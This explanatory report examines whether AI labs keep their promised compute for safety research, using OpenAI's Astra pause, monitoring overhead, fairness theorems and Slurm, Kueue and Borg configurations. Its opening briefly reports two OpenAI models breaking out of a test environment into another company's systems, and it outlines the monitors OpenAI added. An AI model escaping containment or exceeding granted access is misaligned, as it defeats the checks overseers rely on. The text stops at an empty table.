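A month after the index appeared, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. In July, two other OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's own policy may already have required it to pause development of those models.

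OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of other workloads had stopped until engineers could move them to new, more isolated computing environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold, and said the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

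The secure environments could not take every workload at once, and management moved safety workloads first. This had much the same effect as giving them a priority class in a scheduler. OpenAI did not publish how many chips those workloads received or how long they would keep their priority.

A pause can also raise safety's percentage of compute without giving safety researchers more chips. Suppose safety jobs use 5 of a lab's 100 chips, and the lab stops other jobs that were using 40. Safety's share of the running chips rises from 5 per cent to more than 8 per cent, but safety jobs still use 5 chips. If the lab reported only the percentage, it would appear to have given safety work more compute.

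### A different 20 per cent

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning as well as when customers use the model. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute.

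The 20 per cent figure matches the one in the 2023 promise only by coincidence. That promise set aside compute for research, whereas the 2026 figure is a surcharge on particular jobs. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, stresses that the surcharge is not 20 per cent of all internal inference. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors.

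Monitoring's share of a lab's total compute depends heavily on how much of that compute goes to monitored inference. Let *m* be that fraction before the lab adds monitoring. Monitoring then takes 0.2*m* ÷ (1 + 0.2*m*) of the new total. If *m* is a tenth, monitoring takes about 2 per cent of the total, and if *m* is three tenths, it takes a little under 6 per cent. The earlier figure of nearly 17 per cent applies only if the lab uses all its compute for inference and monitors all of it.

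Monitoring is also easier to protect than research. A safety researcher's experiment competes with other jobs for chips and may not get them. But OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A team doing such a run has to include the monitor's compute in the job, so compute for monitoring grows with the work it covers, and nobody has to argue for it every quarter. Management could still drop the requirement.

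A drop from 20 to 5 per cent would also mean different things for the two percentages. If OpenAI's monitoring overhead fell that far because its engineers had built detectors that worked equally well with less compute, that would be good news, whereas a safety research team whose share fell that far would be able to do less research.

### Did deadlines cause the retreat?

A deadline explains the GPT-4o case well. OpenAI's leaders chose a launch date, testing had to be finished by then, and a company representative conceded that time was short. In the other cases, there is little evidence of a deadline. The sources on o3 described a general wish to keep up with rivals, Google's researchers lost their chips to a training run, and Anthropic's stated reasons for changing its policy do not include a launch.

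Competition fits more of the cases, but it is always present, so it can't explain why a commitment gives way in one month and not another. Some cases also have a plausible second explanation, such as Pachocki's scientific doubts about Tworek's project or the difficulty of measuring biological risk.

Much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees: three for GPT-4o, eight for o3 and most of the ten for OpenAI's change of direction. Their accounts make it quite likely that many staff felt rushed or short of compute, but they are a poor guide to how common this was, because people who lost an argument over resources are more likely to contact a reporter. None of these reports includes the number of chips moved between teams. The evidence for Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's pause is firmer because the companies announced them, though they naturally gave the explanations they wanted the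 public to hear.

The August pause suggests that a lab can slow down despite competition. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing when it paused, and Anthropic had just argued that it did not itself need to slow down. However, the Hugging Face breach may have left OpenAI little choice, and Altman still expected to release new models soon. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought the effort looked genuine but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

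OpenAI's management refused compute to researchers in the months before February and stopped the company's own training runs in the summer, and it didn't need an outsider's consent for either decision. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards for a critical model, but OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra might be one. Anthropic has kept the same freedom. In April 2026 it clarified that it may still pause whenever it considers this appropriate, although its policy no longer requires it to.

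Some of this discretion is useful. Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped all runs in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools to reach the internet. This probably stopped some safety experiments too, since testing a model for dangerous behaviour often involves letting it use tools. A rigid guarantee of compute for safety research would have conflicted with that decision. Any workable guarantee therefore needs an exception for security emergencies, which management could abuse.

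### When a lab can fairly revise a promise

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep.

Revising a commitment seems acceptable if the company announces the change before it breaks the promise and gives reasons that outsiders can examine. Anthropic did both, and it offered more disclosure in return. OpenAI handled its shorter testing worse, because the public learned of it from leaks. OpenAI also never published a revision of its 2023 compute promise.

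Anthropic's reasons would be a weaker excuse for abandoning a promised share of compute. A lab can count GPU-hours much more reliably than it can measure whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. It also doesn't need help from governments or rivals to give a tenth of its chips to safety researchers. The competitive argument still applies, because those chips could be training the next model. But the lab would still have nine tenths of its compute to compete with, whereas a lab that pauses alone could fall further behind every month.

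Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap, and they expect this to be relatively cheap. Anthropic updated the policy three times between April and the end of May 2026 but mentioned no such minimum in its summaries of those updates.

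## What fairness theory can guarantee

Even a lab that intends to keep its promise to give its safety team a fifth of its chips needs a rule for dividing them, because teams' needs change from week to week and rarely add up to the number of chips available. Computer scientists and economists have proved theorems about what such rules guarantee.

### One resource

A reservation without lending leaves a team's unused chips idle. Max-min fairness avoids that waste. *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* (2023) defines a division as max-min fair if nobody can have more without taking from someone who has the same amount or less. *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer* gives an equivalent rule for sharing a data network. Each user gets the smaller of its demand and a common limit, which is as high as the supply allows.

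A lab can favour some teams over others by giving every team a weight. Each team then gets the smaller of *d* and *w* × *x*, where *d* is its demand, *w* is its weight, and *x* is the same number for every team. The scheduler raises *x* from zero until the chips run out or every team's demand is met.

The table shows what each team gets in three situations at a hypothetical lab with 1,000 chips, where safety has a weight of 20, products 30 and capability research 50. Each team wants as many chips as it can get unless the table states its demand.

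| Situation | Safety | Products | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three teams want more than their share | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Products needs only 100 chips | 257 | 100 | 643 |
| Safety needs only 50 chips | 50 | 356 | 594 |

In the second row, the product team uses only 100 chips, and the other two teams divide the remaining 900 in the ratio 20 to 50. The safety team's weight therefore guarantees it at least 200 chips whenever it has work for them, and it often gets more. In the third row, the safety team uses only 5 per cent of the chips, even though the scheduler is working correctly. If the lab promised that safety work would *use* 20 per cent, it also has to hire enough researchers to keep 200 chips busy.

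### Several resources

Jobs also need ordinary processors, memory and network capacity, in proportions that differ from team to team. Adding up each team's percentages of every resource and making the totals equal can leave a team worse off than if it had used its own share of the machines separately. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of conference slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives an example with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, in which one of two users gets only 43 per cent of each.

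*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a better rule. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest fraction of, and the rule applies max-min fairness to users' shares of their dominant resources. The standard example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A's dominant resource is therefore memory, since each task takes two ninths of it, and B's is processors, since each task takes a third of them.

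If A runs *y* tasks and B runs *z*, equal dominant shares mean that 2*y*/9 = *z*/3, so *y* = 1.5*z*. The processors run out first, when *y* + 3*z* = 9, which gives *y* = 3 and *z* = 2. A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, so each has two thirds of the resource it needs most.

This division has four properties that Ghodsi and colleagues proved for the rule in general:

- **Sharing incentive:** each user does at least as well as it would with its own fixed fraction of everything. With half the machines each, A could run 2.25 tasks and B only 1.5.
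- **Envy-freeness:** neither user would swap. With B's allocation, A could run half a task, and with A's, B could run one.
- **Pareto efficiency:** nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Four gigabytes of memory stand idle, but they are no use to anyone without a free processor.
- **Strategy-proofness:** no user can get more work done by lying about what it needs.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, proved that all four properties also hold when users have different weights, provided the fixed fraction and the test for envy reflect those weights. In the same example, suppose A is a safety team with a weight of 20 and B is the rest of the lab with a weight of 80. The rule then gives A enough resources for one task, which is 22 per cent of the memory but only 11 per cent of the processors.

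Under this rule, a weight of 20 per cent guarantees a team a fifth of the resource it uses most heavily, which may not be the resource the lab promised. For most AI work the scarce resource is AI chips, and the rule then behaves much like max-min fairness. But a safety team that stores huge records of a model's internal activity might mainly need memory or storage. If the lab had promised that team a fifth of its GPU-hours, the rule could give it far less.

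### Why exaggeration does not pay

Teams do try to trick schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues' slides describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time. Some users ran programs just to occupy the processors. A lab that cut the quota of any team with idle chips would encourage the same behaviour, and the useless programs would inflate the lab's figure for safety compute.

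Under max-min fairness a team has no reason to overstate its demand. If it already has all the chips it needs, extra ones are useless to it. Otherwise, its allocation is limited to *w* × *x*, and a larger request will not raise that limit.

With several resources, a team could also lie about the proportions it needs. Parkes and colleagues give a short proof that such a lie doesn't help either, in the basic case where weights are equal and every team needs some of every resource. Honest reports give every team the same dominant share. If a lie lowers that share or leaves it unchanged, the liar gets no more of the resource it needs most. If the lie raises the share, every other team gets more of every resource, including whichever ran out under honest reports, so less of that resource is left for the liar.

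Suppose user A needs 1 processor per task but claims to need 2. The rule then gives it 4.5 processors and 9 GB, instead of the 3 processors and 12 GB it would have received if it had told the truth. With less memory, it can run only 2.25 tasks instead of 3.

Some sensible rules lack this property. An economist might, for example, give both users equal budgets and let them trade. In the slides' version of this market, B can raise its share of the processors from 55 to 60 per cent by claiming to need twice as much memory as it does.

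The proofs assume that a job given half the resources does half the work, but a training job that needs 512 chips cannot start with 400. Parkes and colleagues show that when tasks are indivisible, no allocation rule can combine strategy-proofness, Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive. A lab that runs large jobs must therefore give up at least one of the three.

### Fair every month, unfair over the year

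Max-min fairness doesn't take past use into account, which matters if a team's needs come in bursts. In the lab with 1,000 chips, suppose the other teams always have work for every chip. For nine months, the safety team needs only 50 chips while it designs experiments and builds tools. Then a new model is ready to study, and the team needs 650 chips for three months. Its average need over the year is 200 chips, a fifth of the total.

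If the scheduler applies weighted max-min fairness month by month, the team gets 50 chips for nine months and 200 for the other three. That is 1,050 chip-months (one chip for one month) out of 12,000, or just under 9 per cent. The scheduler never denies the team its entitlement, but other teams use 1,350 chip-months of its share when it needs less, and the rule doesn't require them to give any back.

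Nobody has published a lab safety team's compute demand over a year, but work that waits for new models probably comes in bursts. Uneven demand is common elsewhere. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) found, in records from Google and the database company Snowflake, that the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average for 40 to 70 per cent of users. It also proved that when *n* users have the same average demand, repeated max-min fairness can give one user more than another by a factor that grows in proportion to *n*.

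### How Karma repays lenders

Karma is an allocation rule based on accounts. The operator first sets alpha, the fraction of each team's fair share that is always available to it on demand. The remaining chips go into a pool, along with any guaranteed chips that teams don't currently need.

A team spends one credit for each chip it borrows from the pool for one period, though teams with larger weights spend less. It earns a credit whenever another team borrows a chip it gave up, and it also receives free credits every period for the part of its share that went into the pool. When teams want more chips than the pool contains, the next chip goes to the borrower with the most credits. When the pool has more than enough, Karma first lends the chips of the donors with the fewest credits, so that they can earn some.

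Vuppalapati and colleagues illustrate this with three users who share six units over five periods and have the same average demand. Under repeated max-min fairness, user A gets 10 units in total and user C gets 5. Under Karma with an alpha of one half, each user gets 8. The difference comes mainly from the fourth period, when demand exceeds supply. C has used little so far and has 11 credits, compared with 6 for A and 7 for B, so C gets all three spare units as well as its guaranteed one.

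Theorems about Karma show that it is Pareto efficient in every period. They also show that a user can never increase its total by overstating its demand, because the surplus chips are useless to it and use up credits that it will want later. Understating demand can raise a user's total, since a user that pretends to need nothing now gets priority later, but by at most 50%, or 100% when users have different weights. The user would also have to know every other user's future demand, and it could lose most of its allocation if it guessed wrong. In each new period, Karma makes the smallest total as large as possible given past allocations.

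Vuppalapati and colleagues proved these results only for an alpha of zero, where nothing is guaranteed at any particular moment, although they used one half in their main experiments. They also assumed a single resource and enough starting credits that nobody runs out. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021) partly addressed these limitations in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*. They studied a mechanism closely related to Karma and showed that the limit on what a user can gain by lying still holds when each user keeps a guaranteed fraction. They also extended the approach to several resources, where users can gain more by lying.

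In tests, Vuppalapati and colleagues used Karma to share fast memory among 100 users, with demands taken from the Snowflake records. The user who got the most memory received 1.5 times as much as the user who got the least, compared with 4 times under max-min fairness. Karma also cut the gap in speed between the typical user and the slowest by a factor of 2.4. About 95 per cent of the memory was in use under both rules.

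This is good evidence that credits work for memory, but weaker evidence that they work for AI chips. The experiment lasted 15 minutes and reassigned memory every second. Reassigning hundreds of chips would mean stopping other teams' jobs, and a job that needs all its chips at once can't use them a few at a time. Vuppalapati and colleagues list such all-or-nothing jobs as an open problem. Karma also counts every chip as equal, however fast it is.

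### A safety team with credits

Alpha affects how much compute the safety team gets over the year if it needs 50 chips for nine months and then 650 for three. If alpha is zero, the team has by far the strongest claim when its busy period begins, so it gets all 650 chips for three months and finishes the year with exactly 20 per cent. If alpha is one half, the other teams always keep 400 chips, so the safety team can have at most 600 and finishes with 18.75 per cent. If alpha is one, the other teams keep all 800 of their chips, and the safety team gets back none of the compute it left unused.

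Credits would probably have done little for OpenAI's Superalignment team. A team earns credits by using less than its share, and one with a very small quota and plenty of work would have earned hardly any.

A low alpha is risky for a safety team whose needs are steady. Suppose the team uses exactly 200 chips every month and never borrows. The product team is idle for nine months, and capability research borrows its 300 chips. The product team then returns and requests all 1,000 chips. With an alpha of zero, Karma grants that request for nearly three months because the product team's total is the lowest. The safety team gets no chips during that time, even though only capability research borrowed.

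*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) identifies this flaw and proposes a different rule, LendRecoup, which makes borrowers repay lenders. A team that owes nothing can always have its full share. Each team's claim grows by the amount it has lent and shrinks by the amount it has borrowed. In the last example, the product team would get 800 chips, safety would keep its 200, and capability research would get none until it had repaid its debt.

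The table applies the rules to both kinds of safety team.

| Rule | Bursty team's share of the year's compute | Steady team's chips when the product team returns |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness, month by month | 8.75% | 200 |
| Karma, alpha of zero | 20% | 0 |
| Karma, alpha of one half | 18.75% | 100 |
| LendRecoup | 20% | 200 |

Zahedi and Freeman simulated the same rules with Google records from 2011. Under Karma, about 36 per cent of users did worse than they would have with a fixed share, though the worst-off lost about 4 per cent on average. Under LendRecoup, no user did worse. The records covered requests for ordinary processors, and the simulation set each user's share equal to its average demand, which a real lab would not know in advance.

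LendRecoup also has a drawback. Zahedi and Freeman prove that if a rule treats users alike, repays lenders in this way and wastes nothing, it cannot be fully strategy-proof. In their five-round counterexample, a user that needs one unit in the first round pretends to need none. It lends the unit, is repaid later, and ends with 4.5 units instead of 4. This weakness seems tolerable in a lab, because the trick depends on what other teams will want months later.

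Debt could be a bigger problem for safety researchers. Suppose the rest of the lab needs only 350 chips for the three months before a large training run, and the safety team uses the other 650. When the run starts, both LendRecoup and Karma with an alpha of zero would give the safety team no chips for almost seven months, until its share of total usage fell back to a fifth. The team would lose access because it had used chips that nobody else wanted, and it might have none for testing the new model when it was finished. Many real schedulers reduce this debt by gradually discounting past usage, but that also erases part of what is owed to a team that lends chips and waits to reclaim them.

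A lab that wants to protect safety work must therefore decide whether it is promising a fifth of the chips at every moment or a fifth over the year. A reservation suits steady work such as monitoring, while credits suit large experiments that follow a new model. The lab could divide the promised fifth between the two, and should say when a team's credits expire.

### Who sets the weights

In all this work, the teams are the only players. They may lie about their needs, and the theorems limit what they can gain by lying. The operator is neutral and applies the rule exactly as written, using weights set outside the model. Parkes and colleagues assume that every user has a "publicly known weight" reflecting what it contributed to the pool. In their slides, Ghodsi and colleagues suggest giving weights "according to importance" and list the separation of mechanism from policy as an advantage of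 max-min fairness.

That separation makes sense for software designers, because one program can then serve any organisation's priorities. It also means that the theorems protect a safety team from other teams, so a product group can't crowd it out by inflating its requests. But a lab's promise of 20 per cent is a promise about policy, which the theorems do not cover.

Every theorem still holds if management lowers the safety team's weight from 20 to 5 and raises the others' to 95. When everyone is busy, the team then gets 50 chips and the rest of the lab gets 950. This division is Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. It keeps the sharing incentive because the team does as well as it would with a fixed 5 per cent. It is also envy-free, because the test scales the others' 950 chips by 5/95 before comparing them with the team's 50.

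Management can get a similar result without changing the safety team's weight. If it creates a new account with a weight of 25, the weights add up to 125, and the safety team's weight of 20 gives it only 16 per cent of the chips. If it moves 400 of the 1,000 chips to a separate cluster for a product launch, the safety team still gets a fifth of what remains, but that is only 120 chips.

Credits are another weak point because they are only entries in a ledger that the operator controls. The bursty safety team gives up compute for nine months in return for a claim on more in the following three. Management could raise alpha or reset the balances just before those three months begin, and would be most tempted to if they coincided with a release. A team that doubts the ledger will do better to use its chips every month, even on work that isn't worth doing.

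The theory also assumes that users own hardware they can withdraw. Zahedi and Freeman describe the sharing incentive as a guarantee of stability, because users who do badly in a shared system may opt out and go back to their own machines. A university department that had paid for a fifth of a cluster could threaten to withdraw its share. A lab's safety team owns no chips, so if management cuts its weight, the team can complain or its members can resign, but they can't withdraw 200 chips from the cluster.

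## What scheduling software can and cannot promise

A safety team that can't take its chips elsewhere depends on how the lab configures its scheduler. The large labs say little about their own systems, but three well-documented schedulers show what such software can do. Slurm, an open-source scheduler maintained by the company SchedMD, is common on research supercomputers. Kueue adds queues and quotas to Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines. Borg is the system Google built for its own data centres.

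Suppose a cluster has 10,000 identical GPUs and safety research has a 20 per cent share, or 2,000. The lab wants to train its next model on 9,000 GPUs for 60 days and has ruled that nothing may preempt this release run. If the safety team has work for all its GPUs, the two need 11,000 in total, and no scheduler can satisfy both. Over the 60 days, safety's share is 120,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU for one day), and the release run needs 540,000.

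### Reservations

To create a reservation in Slurm, an administrator chooses the machines, the people or accounts that may use them, and the start and end times. A reservation can last an hour every day or have no end. According to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, no other jobs can use the reserved machines. If the safety team has reserved 2,000 of a cluster's 10,000 GPUs, a release run that needs more than the remaining 8,000 can't start, however important it is.

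The release team could redesign its run for 8,000 chips. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the run would then take 67.5 days, so keeping the promise would delay the release by 7.5 days.

The delay is harder to justify if the safety team isn't using all its chips. Suppose it uses 60 per cent of them, so its jobs run on 1,200 GPUs and the other 800, or 8 per cent of the cluster, stand idle. The release run could have finished in a little over 61 days with those 800. Idle chips therefore account for about six of the seven and a half days' delay, which a safety team would struggle to defend in the weeks before a launch.

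Slurm's usage reports can hide this waste because Slurm counts idle reserved machines as used by the accounts that hold the reservation. The reports would show 120,000 GPU-days for safety over the 60 days, although safety jobs had run for only 72,000.

A reservation also has to exist before the release run starts. By default, Slurm can reserve only machines that are due to be free at the start time. If management creates the reservation a day after the run begins, the safety team may have to wait 59 days for it. An administrator can set the reservation to ignore running jobs, but then somebody has to cancel them by hand. A reservation for a future date works better because, as the date approaches, Slurm starts only jobs that can finish in time.

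A reservation is fairly robust once it is in place. Slurm replaces reserved machines that break down, and nobody can delete a reservation while jobs are running in it. But an administrator can override a reservation by creating a second one on top of it. SchedMD allows this so that engineers can take a whole cluster down for maintenance without cancelling everyone's reservations. While the second reservation lasts, the safety team can't use the machines it covers, even though the team's own reservation is still listed.

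### Ceilings on the other teams

Slurm can also limit the number of GPUs that a group of users occupies at one time. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* defines this limit as a maximum, so setting the safety team's limit at 2,000 prevents the team from using more than 2,000 GPUs but doesn't reserve any for it. If other teams fill the cluster first, the safety team gets none.

To protect the safety team, the administrator has to limit the other teams' combined use to 8,000 chips. The 9,000-chip run then stays in the queue or, if the administrator prefers, Slurm rejects it on submission. This works much like a reservation and leaves the same 800 chips idle when the safety team has little to run, but it doesn't tie the team to particular machines.

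A hurried lab could easily get around this kind of limit, perhaps without meaning to. Changes take effect at once, but when an administrator lowers a limit, Slurm does not stop jobs that are already running. Suppose management raises the limit on the other teams from 8,000 GPUs to 9,000 for one afternoon, when the safety team happens to be using only half its chips. The release run starts, and it continues for 60 days even though the administrator restores the old limit that evening. The safety team loses up to 60,000 GPU-days because of an exception that lasted a few hours.

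Some schedulers work differently. In AWS Batch, Amazon's cloud scheduling service, lowering a team's limit can make its running jobs eligible for preemption, according to AWS. The lab could then correct its mistake the same evening, but management could also cut the safety team's limit and stop its experiments halfway through.

OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got the oldest hardware, so a lab might want to guarantee its safety team a fifth of the newest GPUs by limiting everyone else to four fifths. But Slurm doesn't enforce a limit on one type of GPU if a job asks for "a GPU" without naming the type. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and suggests a short script that rejects such requests.

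### Lending and reclaiming

Kueue is designed to avoid the idle chips. Each team submits its jobs to a queue with a nominal quota, the team's own allotment. Queues in the same group, or cohort, can borrow one another's unused quota. A borrowing limit caps how much a queue can take from the others, and a lending limit caps how much it lends. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* explains that a queue without a lending limit can lend all the quota it isn't using.

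Suppose the safety team has a nominal quota of 2,000 GPUs and all the other teams share a queue with a quota of 8,000. The release run has to borrow 1,000 from the safety team. While the safety team is using 1,200, only 800 are idle, so the run waits. On Friday some safety experiments finish, the team's usage drops to 1,000, and Kueue admits the run. On Monday the safety researchers submit new experiments that need the 1,000 GPUs the run is using.

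What happens next depends on a setting called *reclaimWithinCohort*, which has three possible values and defaults to *Never*. With that setting, Kueue gives the safety team any chips that come free before it lets others borrow more, but it won't stop a job that is already running. The team's new experiments therefore wait until the release run ends, two months after the team lent half its quota over a weekend.

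The second value, *LowerPriority*, lets the safety team's jobs preempt borrowers that have a lower priority. This doesn't help if the lab has given its release run a high priority, as most labs would. The third value, *Any*, lets the team take back its quota from any borrower, whatever its priority. But Kueue evicts whole jobs, and the only borrower here is the 9,000-chip release run, so a researcher who wanted eight GPUs for the afternoon would stop the entire run.

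A lab that has promised not to preempt its release run must therefore keep that run from borrowing compute. It could put release runs in their own queue with a borrowing limit of zero, and let only smaller jobs borrow. A scheduler that NVIDIA documents has a similar built-in rule. Only low-priority jobs can borrow GPUs from another pool, and the pool's owner gets them back by submitting a normal-priority job.

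Under this arrangement the release run uses 8,000 chips, as it did under a reservation, but other teams can now run small experiments on the safety team's 800 idle chips. Kueue's *Preemption* describes how the software selects jobs to stop when the safety team wants those chips back. It considers only queues that are over their own quota, so the interruptions fall on the teams that borrowed. It starts with the lowest-priority jobs and, among those, the most recently admitted, then checks whether it can spare any job on the list.

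Letting the release run borrow chips may even be worthwhile. If the run used 800 borrowed chips and saved its progress every hour, an eviction would lose at most an hour's work on 8,800 chips, or about 370 GPU-days. The borrowed chips do that much work in about half a day. The release team would therefore gain from borrowing if it could restart quickly on 8,000 chips and the safety team's needs didn't change several times a day. A lab might reconsider whether the run has to be non-preemptible.

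The safety team may not want to wait for evictions every time it starts a job. A lending limit of 500 would keep borrowers off 1,500 of its GPUs. When the team was using 1,200, it could get 300 more immediately and the other 500 after an eviction. Lowering the limit makes the quota more like a reservation, and at zero the team lends nothing.

Kueue also allows a separate quota for each model of GPU, but it normally assigns a job to the first model on the queue's list that has enough unused quota. If the administrator lists the oldest chips first, the team's jobs will run on those, and its quota of new chips will be idle and available for others to borrow.

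An administrator can also pause a queue without changing its quota, so the configuration would still show the safety team's 2,000 GPUs. One setting stops Kueue from admitting new jobs, and another also evicts the running ones.

### Priority tiers

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that relies mainly on priority. Borg runs everything from web search to overnight data processing, on groups of about 10,000 machines. It has four priority bands: monitoring, production, batch, and best effort. If there aren't enough free resources for a job, Borg kills lower-priority tasks until there are, then puts the killed tasks back in the queue. Tasks can request a warning to give them time to save their work, and they get one about 80 per cent of the time.

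The one exception to this order is that tasks in the production band may not preempt one another, even when one has a slightly higher priority. Without this rule, a task that lost its place could push out a lower-priority one, which could push out another, and so on through the cluster.

Borg has a separate check for whether to accept a job at all. A team buys quota for an amount of resources at a given priority, usually for some months, and pays more for higher priorities. Borg immediately rejects any job that exceeds its owner's quota. Google sells only as much production quota as the machines can support, so a team that has bought some can expect its jobs to run, unless the free capacity is too scattered for them to fit.

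In the lab with 10,000 GPUs, suppose safety research is in the batch band and the release run is in the production band. When the run arrives, Borg kills safety jobs until 9,000 GPUs are free. The safety team is left with at most 1,000 and has no claim to the rest.

If both jobs are in the production band, the safety team does much better. It has production quota for 2,000 GPUs, so Google's rule leaves 8,000 for everyone else, and Borg rejects the release team's 9,000-GPU run on submission. This protection comes from the limit on total quota. The rule against preemption is not enough by itself, because if management gave the release team quota for 9,000 GPUs anyway, whichever job started first would keep its place.

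Low-priority quota gives much less assurance of getting compute. Google deliberately sells more of it than it can supply, and every user has infinite quota at priority zero. A lab could truthfully announce that its safety researchers had quota for 2,000 GPUs, or 20,000, while their jobs waited indefinitely in the lowest band. Anyone assessing such a promise needs to know the quota's priority as well as its amount.

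If the lab gives its safety team a budget for buying quota, instead of a fixed number of chips, the budget will probably buy less when chips are scarce, as the credits at Google Brain did.

Priority tiers make good use of idle capacity, because low-priority jobs can run on whatever the production jobs leave free, and Google's scheduler, Borg, can remove them at any time. This matters a great deal at Google, where teams buy more production quota than they need to guard against future shortages. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) found in *Borg* that production jobs used only about 30 per cent of the processing capacity allocated to them in May 2019. That figure is for ordinary processors, which several programs can share more easily than they can share a GPU.

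Slurm has tiers too, but preemption is off by default. SchedMD's *Preemption* describes how an administrator can divide jobs into partitions with different tiers and choose whether Slurm cancels, requeues or suspends the jobs it preempts. Suspended jobs stay in memory, so suspension suits large training jobs badly. The administrator can also switch preemption off for the top tier, or set a minimum running time before Slurm may preempt a job. With the minimum, a lab that wasn't willing to put safety research in the top tier could at least guarantee each experiment, say, 24 hours without preemption.

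### Fair share

Fair share is the least strict of these tools. Slurm ranks waiting jobs by a weighted sum of factors, such as how long the job has waited, how big it is, and whether its owners have already used their share of the cluster. SchedMD's current manual page, *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, states that this last factor "does not involve a fixed allotment". A team that has used more than its share can keep running jobs whenever the machines would otherwise be idle.

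In the example, the release run starts when it reaches the front of the queue and 9,000 GPUs are free. The safety team's jobs soon move to the front, but fair share doesn't stop running jobs, so only 1,000 GPUs are left for them, or fewer if other teams are using some. By the end of the run, the safety team has had at most 60,000 GPU-days and is at least 60,000 short.

Slurm has used two formulas for this factor. Let *S* be an account's share of the cluster and *U* its share of recent usage, both as fractions. The older formula, which SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* sets out, is in its simplest form

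F = 2^(−*U*/*S*).

An account that has used exactly its share scores 0.5, and one that has used less than its share scores higher. At the end of the release run, safety has a share of 0.2 and usage of about 0.1, so it scores 0.71. The rest of the lab, with a share of 0.8 and usage of 0.9, scores 0.46.

Since version 19.05, Slurm has by default used a different method, Fair Tree, which divides *S* by *U*. A result above 1 means an account has used less than its share. Safety's result is 2 and the rest of the lab's is 0.89. Slurm then ranks all the users in the cluster, placing everyone in the account with the higher result above everyone in the other. According to SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, a user's fair-share factor is their rank divided by the number of users, and the highest-ranked user has a factor of 1.

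A ranking does not reflect the size of the shortfall. A safety team 60,000 GPU-days short gets the same ranks as one that is one GPU-hour short. The difference between neighbouring ranks is also small, so other factors can easily outweigh it.

Suppose the cluster has 100 users, ten of them in the safety team, and the lab adopts the weights in SchedMD's first sample configuration, 10,000 for fair share and 1,000 for job size, with larger jobs favoured. The ten safety researchers have fair-share factors from 1.00 down to 0.91, and the highest-ranked person outside the team has 0.90. That person submits another 9,000-chip run, while each safety researcher submits a 500-chip job. If all the jobs have waited equally long, the large run scores 9,000 for fair share and 900 for size, a total of 9,900. The lowest-ranked safety researcher's job scores 9,100 and 50, a total of 9,150. Only two of the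 ten safety jobs rank ahead of the large run, although the team has just lost half its share for two months.

Real sites often give fair share less weight than this. At one US national laboratory, it accounts for about half of a job's priority, according to NLR's *slurm fairshare refresher*.

A lab could make fair share ineffective in several other ways. Slurm considers jobs in a higher tier first, whatever their priority numbers, so the lab could put release runs in a higher tier than safety research. Fair share also measures only the use of ordinary processors by default, and counts GPUs only if an administrator gives them a weight. Finally, Slurm multiplies each job's usage by a factor set for its class of jobs. If the release run's class had a factor of zero, the run's 540,000 GPU-days would not count. The safety team would then appear to have used nearly everything, and its jobs would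 go to the back of the queue when the run ended.

### How quickly a shortfall fades

Even if the lab does none of this, Slurm discounts past usage over time. An administrator chooses the half-life, which the manual lists as seven days by default for both formulas. With that default, usage from a week ago counts half as much as usage from today, and usage from two weeks ago counts a quarter as much.

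This discounting erases most of the safety team's claim. During the release run the team falls 1,000 GPU-days further behind every day. With a half-life of *h* days, the part of the shortfall that still counts when the run ends is

1,000 × (*h* ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−60/*h*)).

For a half-life of seven days this comes to about 10,000 GPU-days. The scheduler has written off the other 50,000.

The team can't recover even that much in full, because the discounting continues while it catches up. Suppose the team had exactly its share before the run, the cluster is always full, and after the run the team has enough work for 4,000 GPUs. For about four days, Slurm calculates that the team has had less than its share and runs its jobs first. The team recovers about 8,200 GPU-days in that time, then loses its priority. The table gives the same calculation for other settings.

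| Half-life of past usage | Shortfall that still counts when the run ends (GPU-days) | Days for which safety then has priority | Shortfall recovered (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
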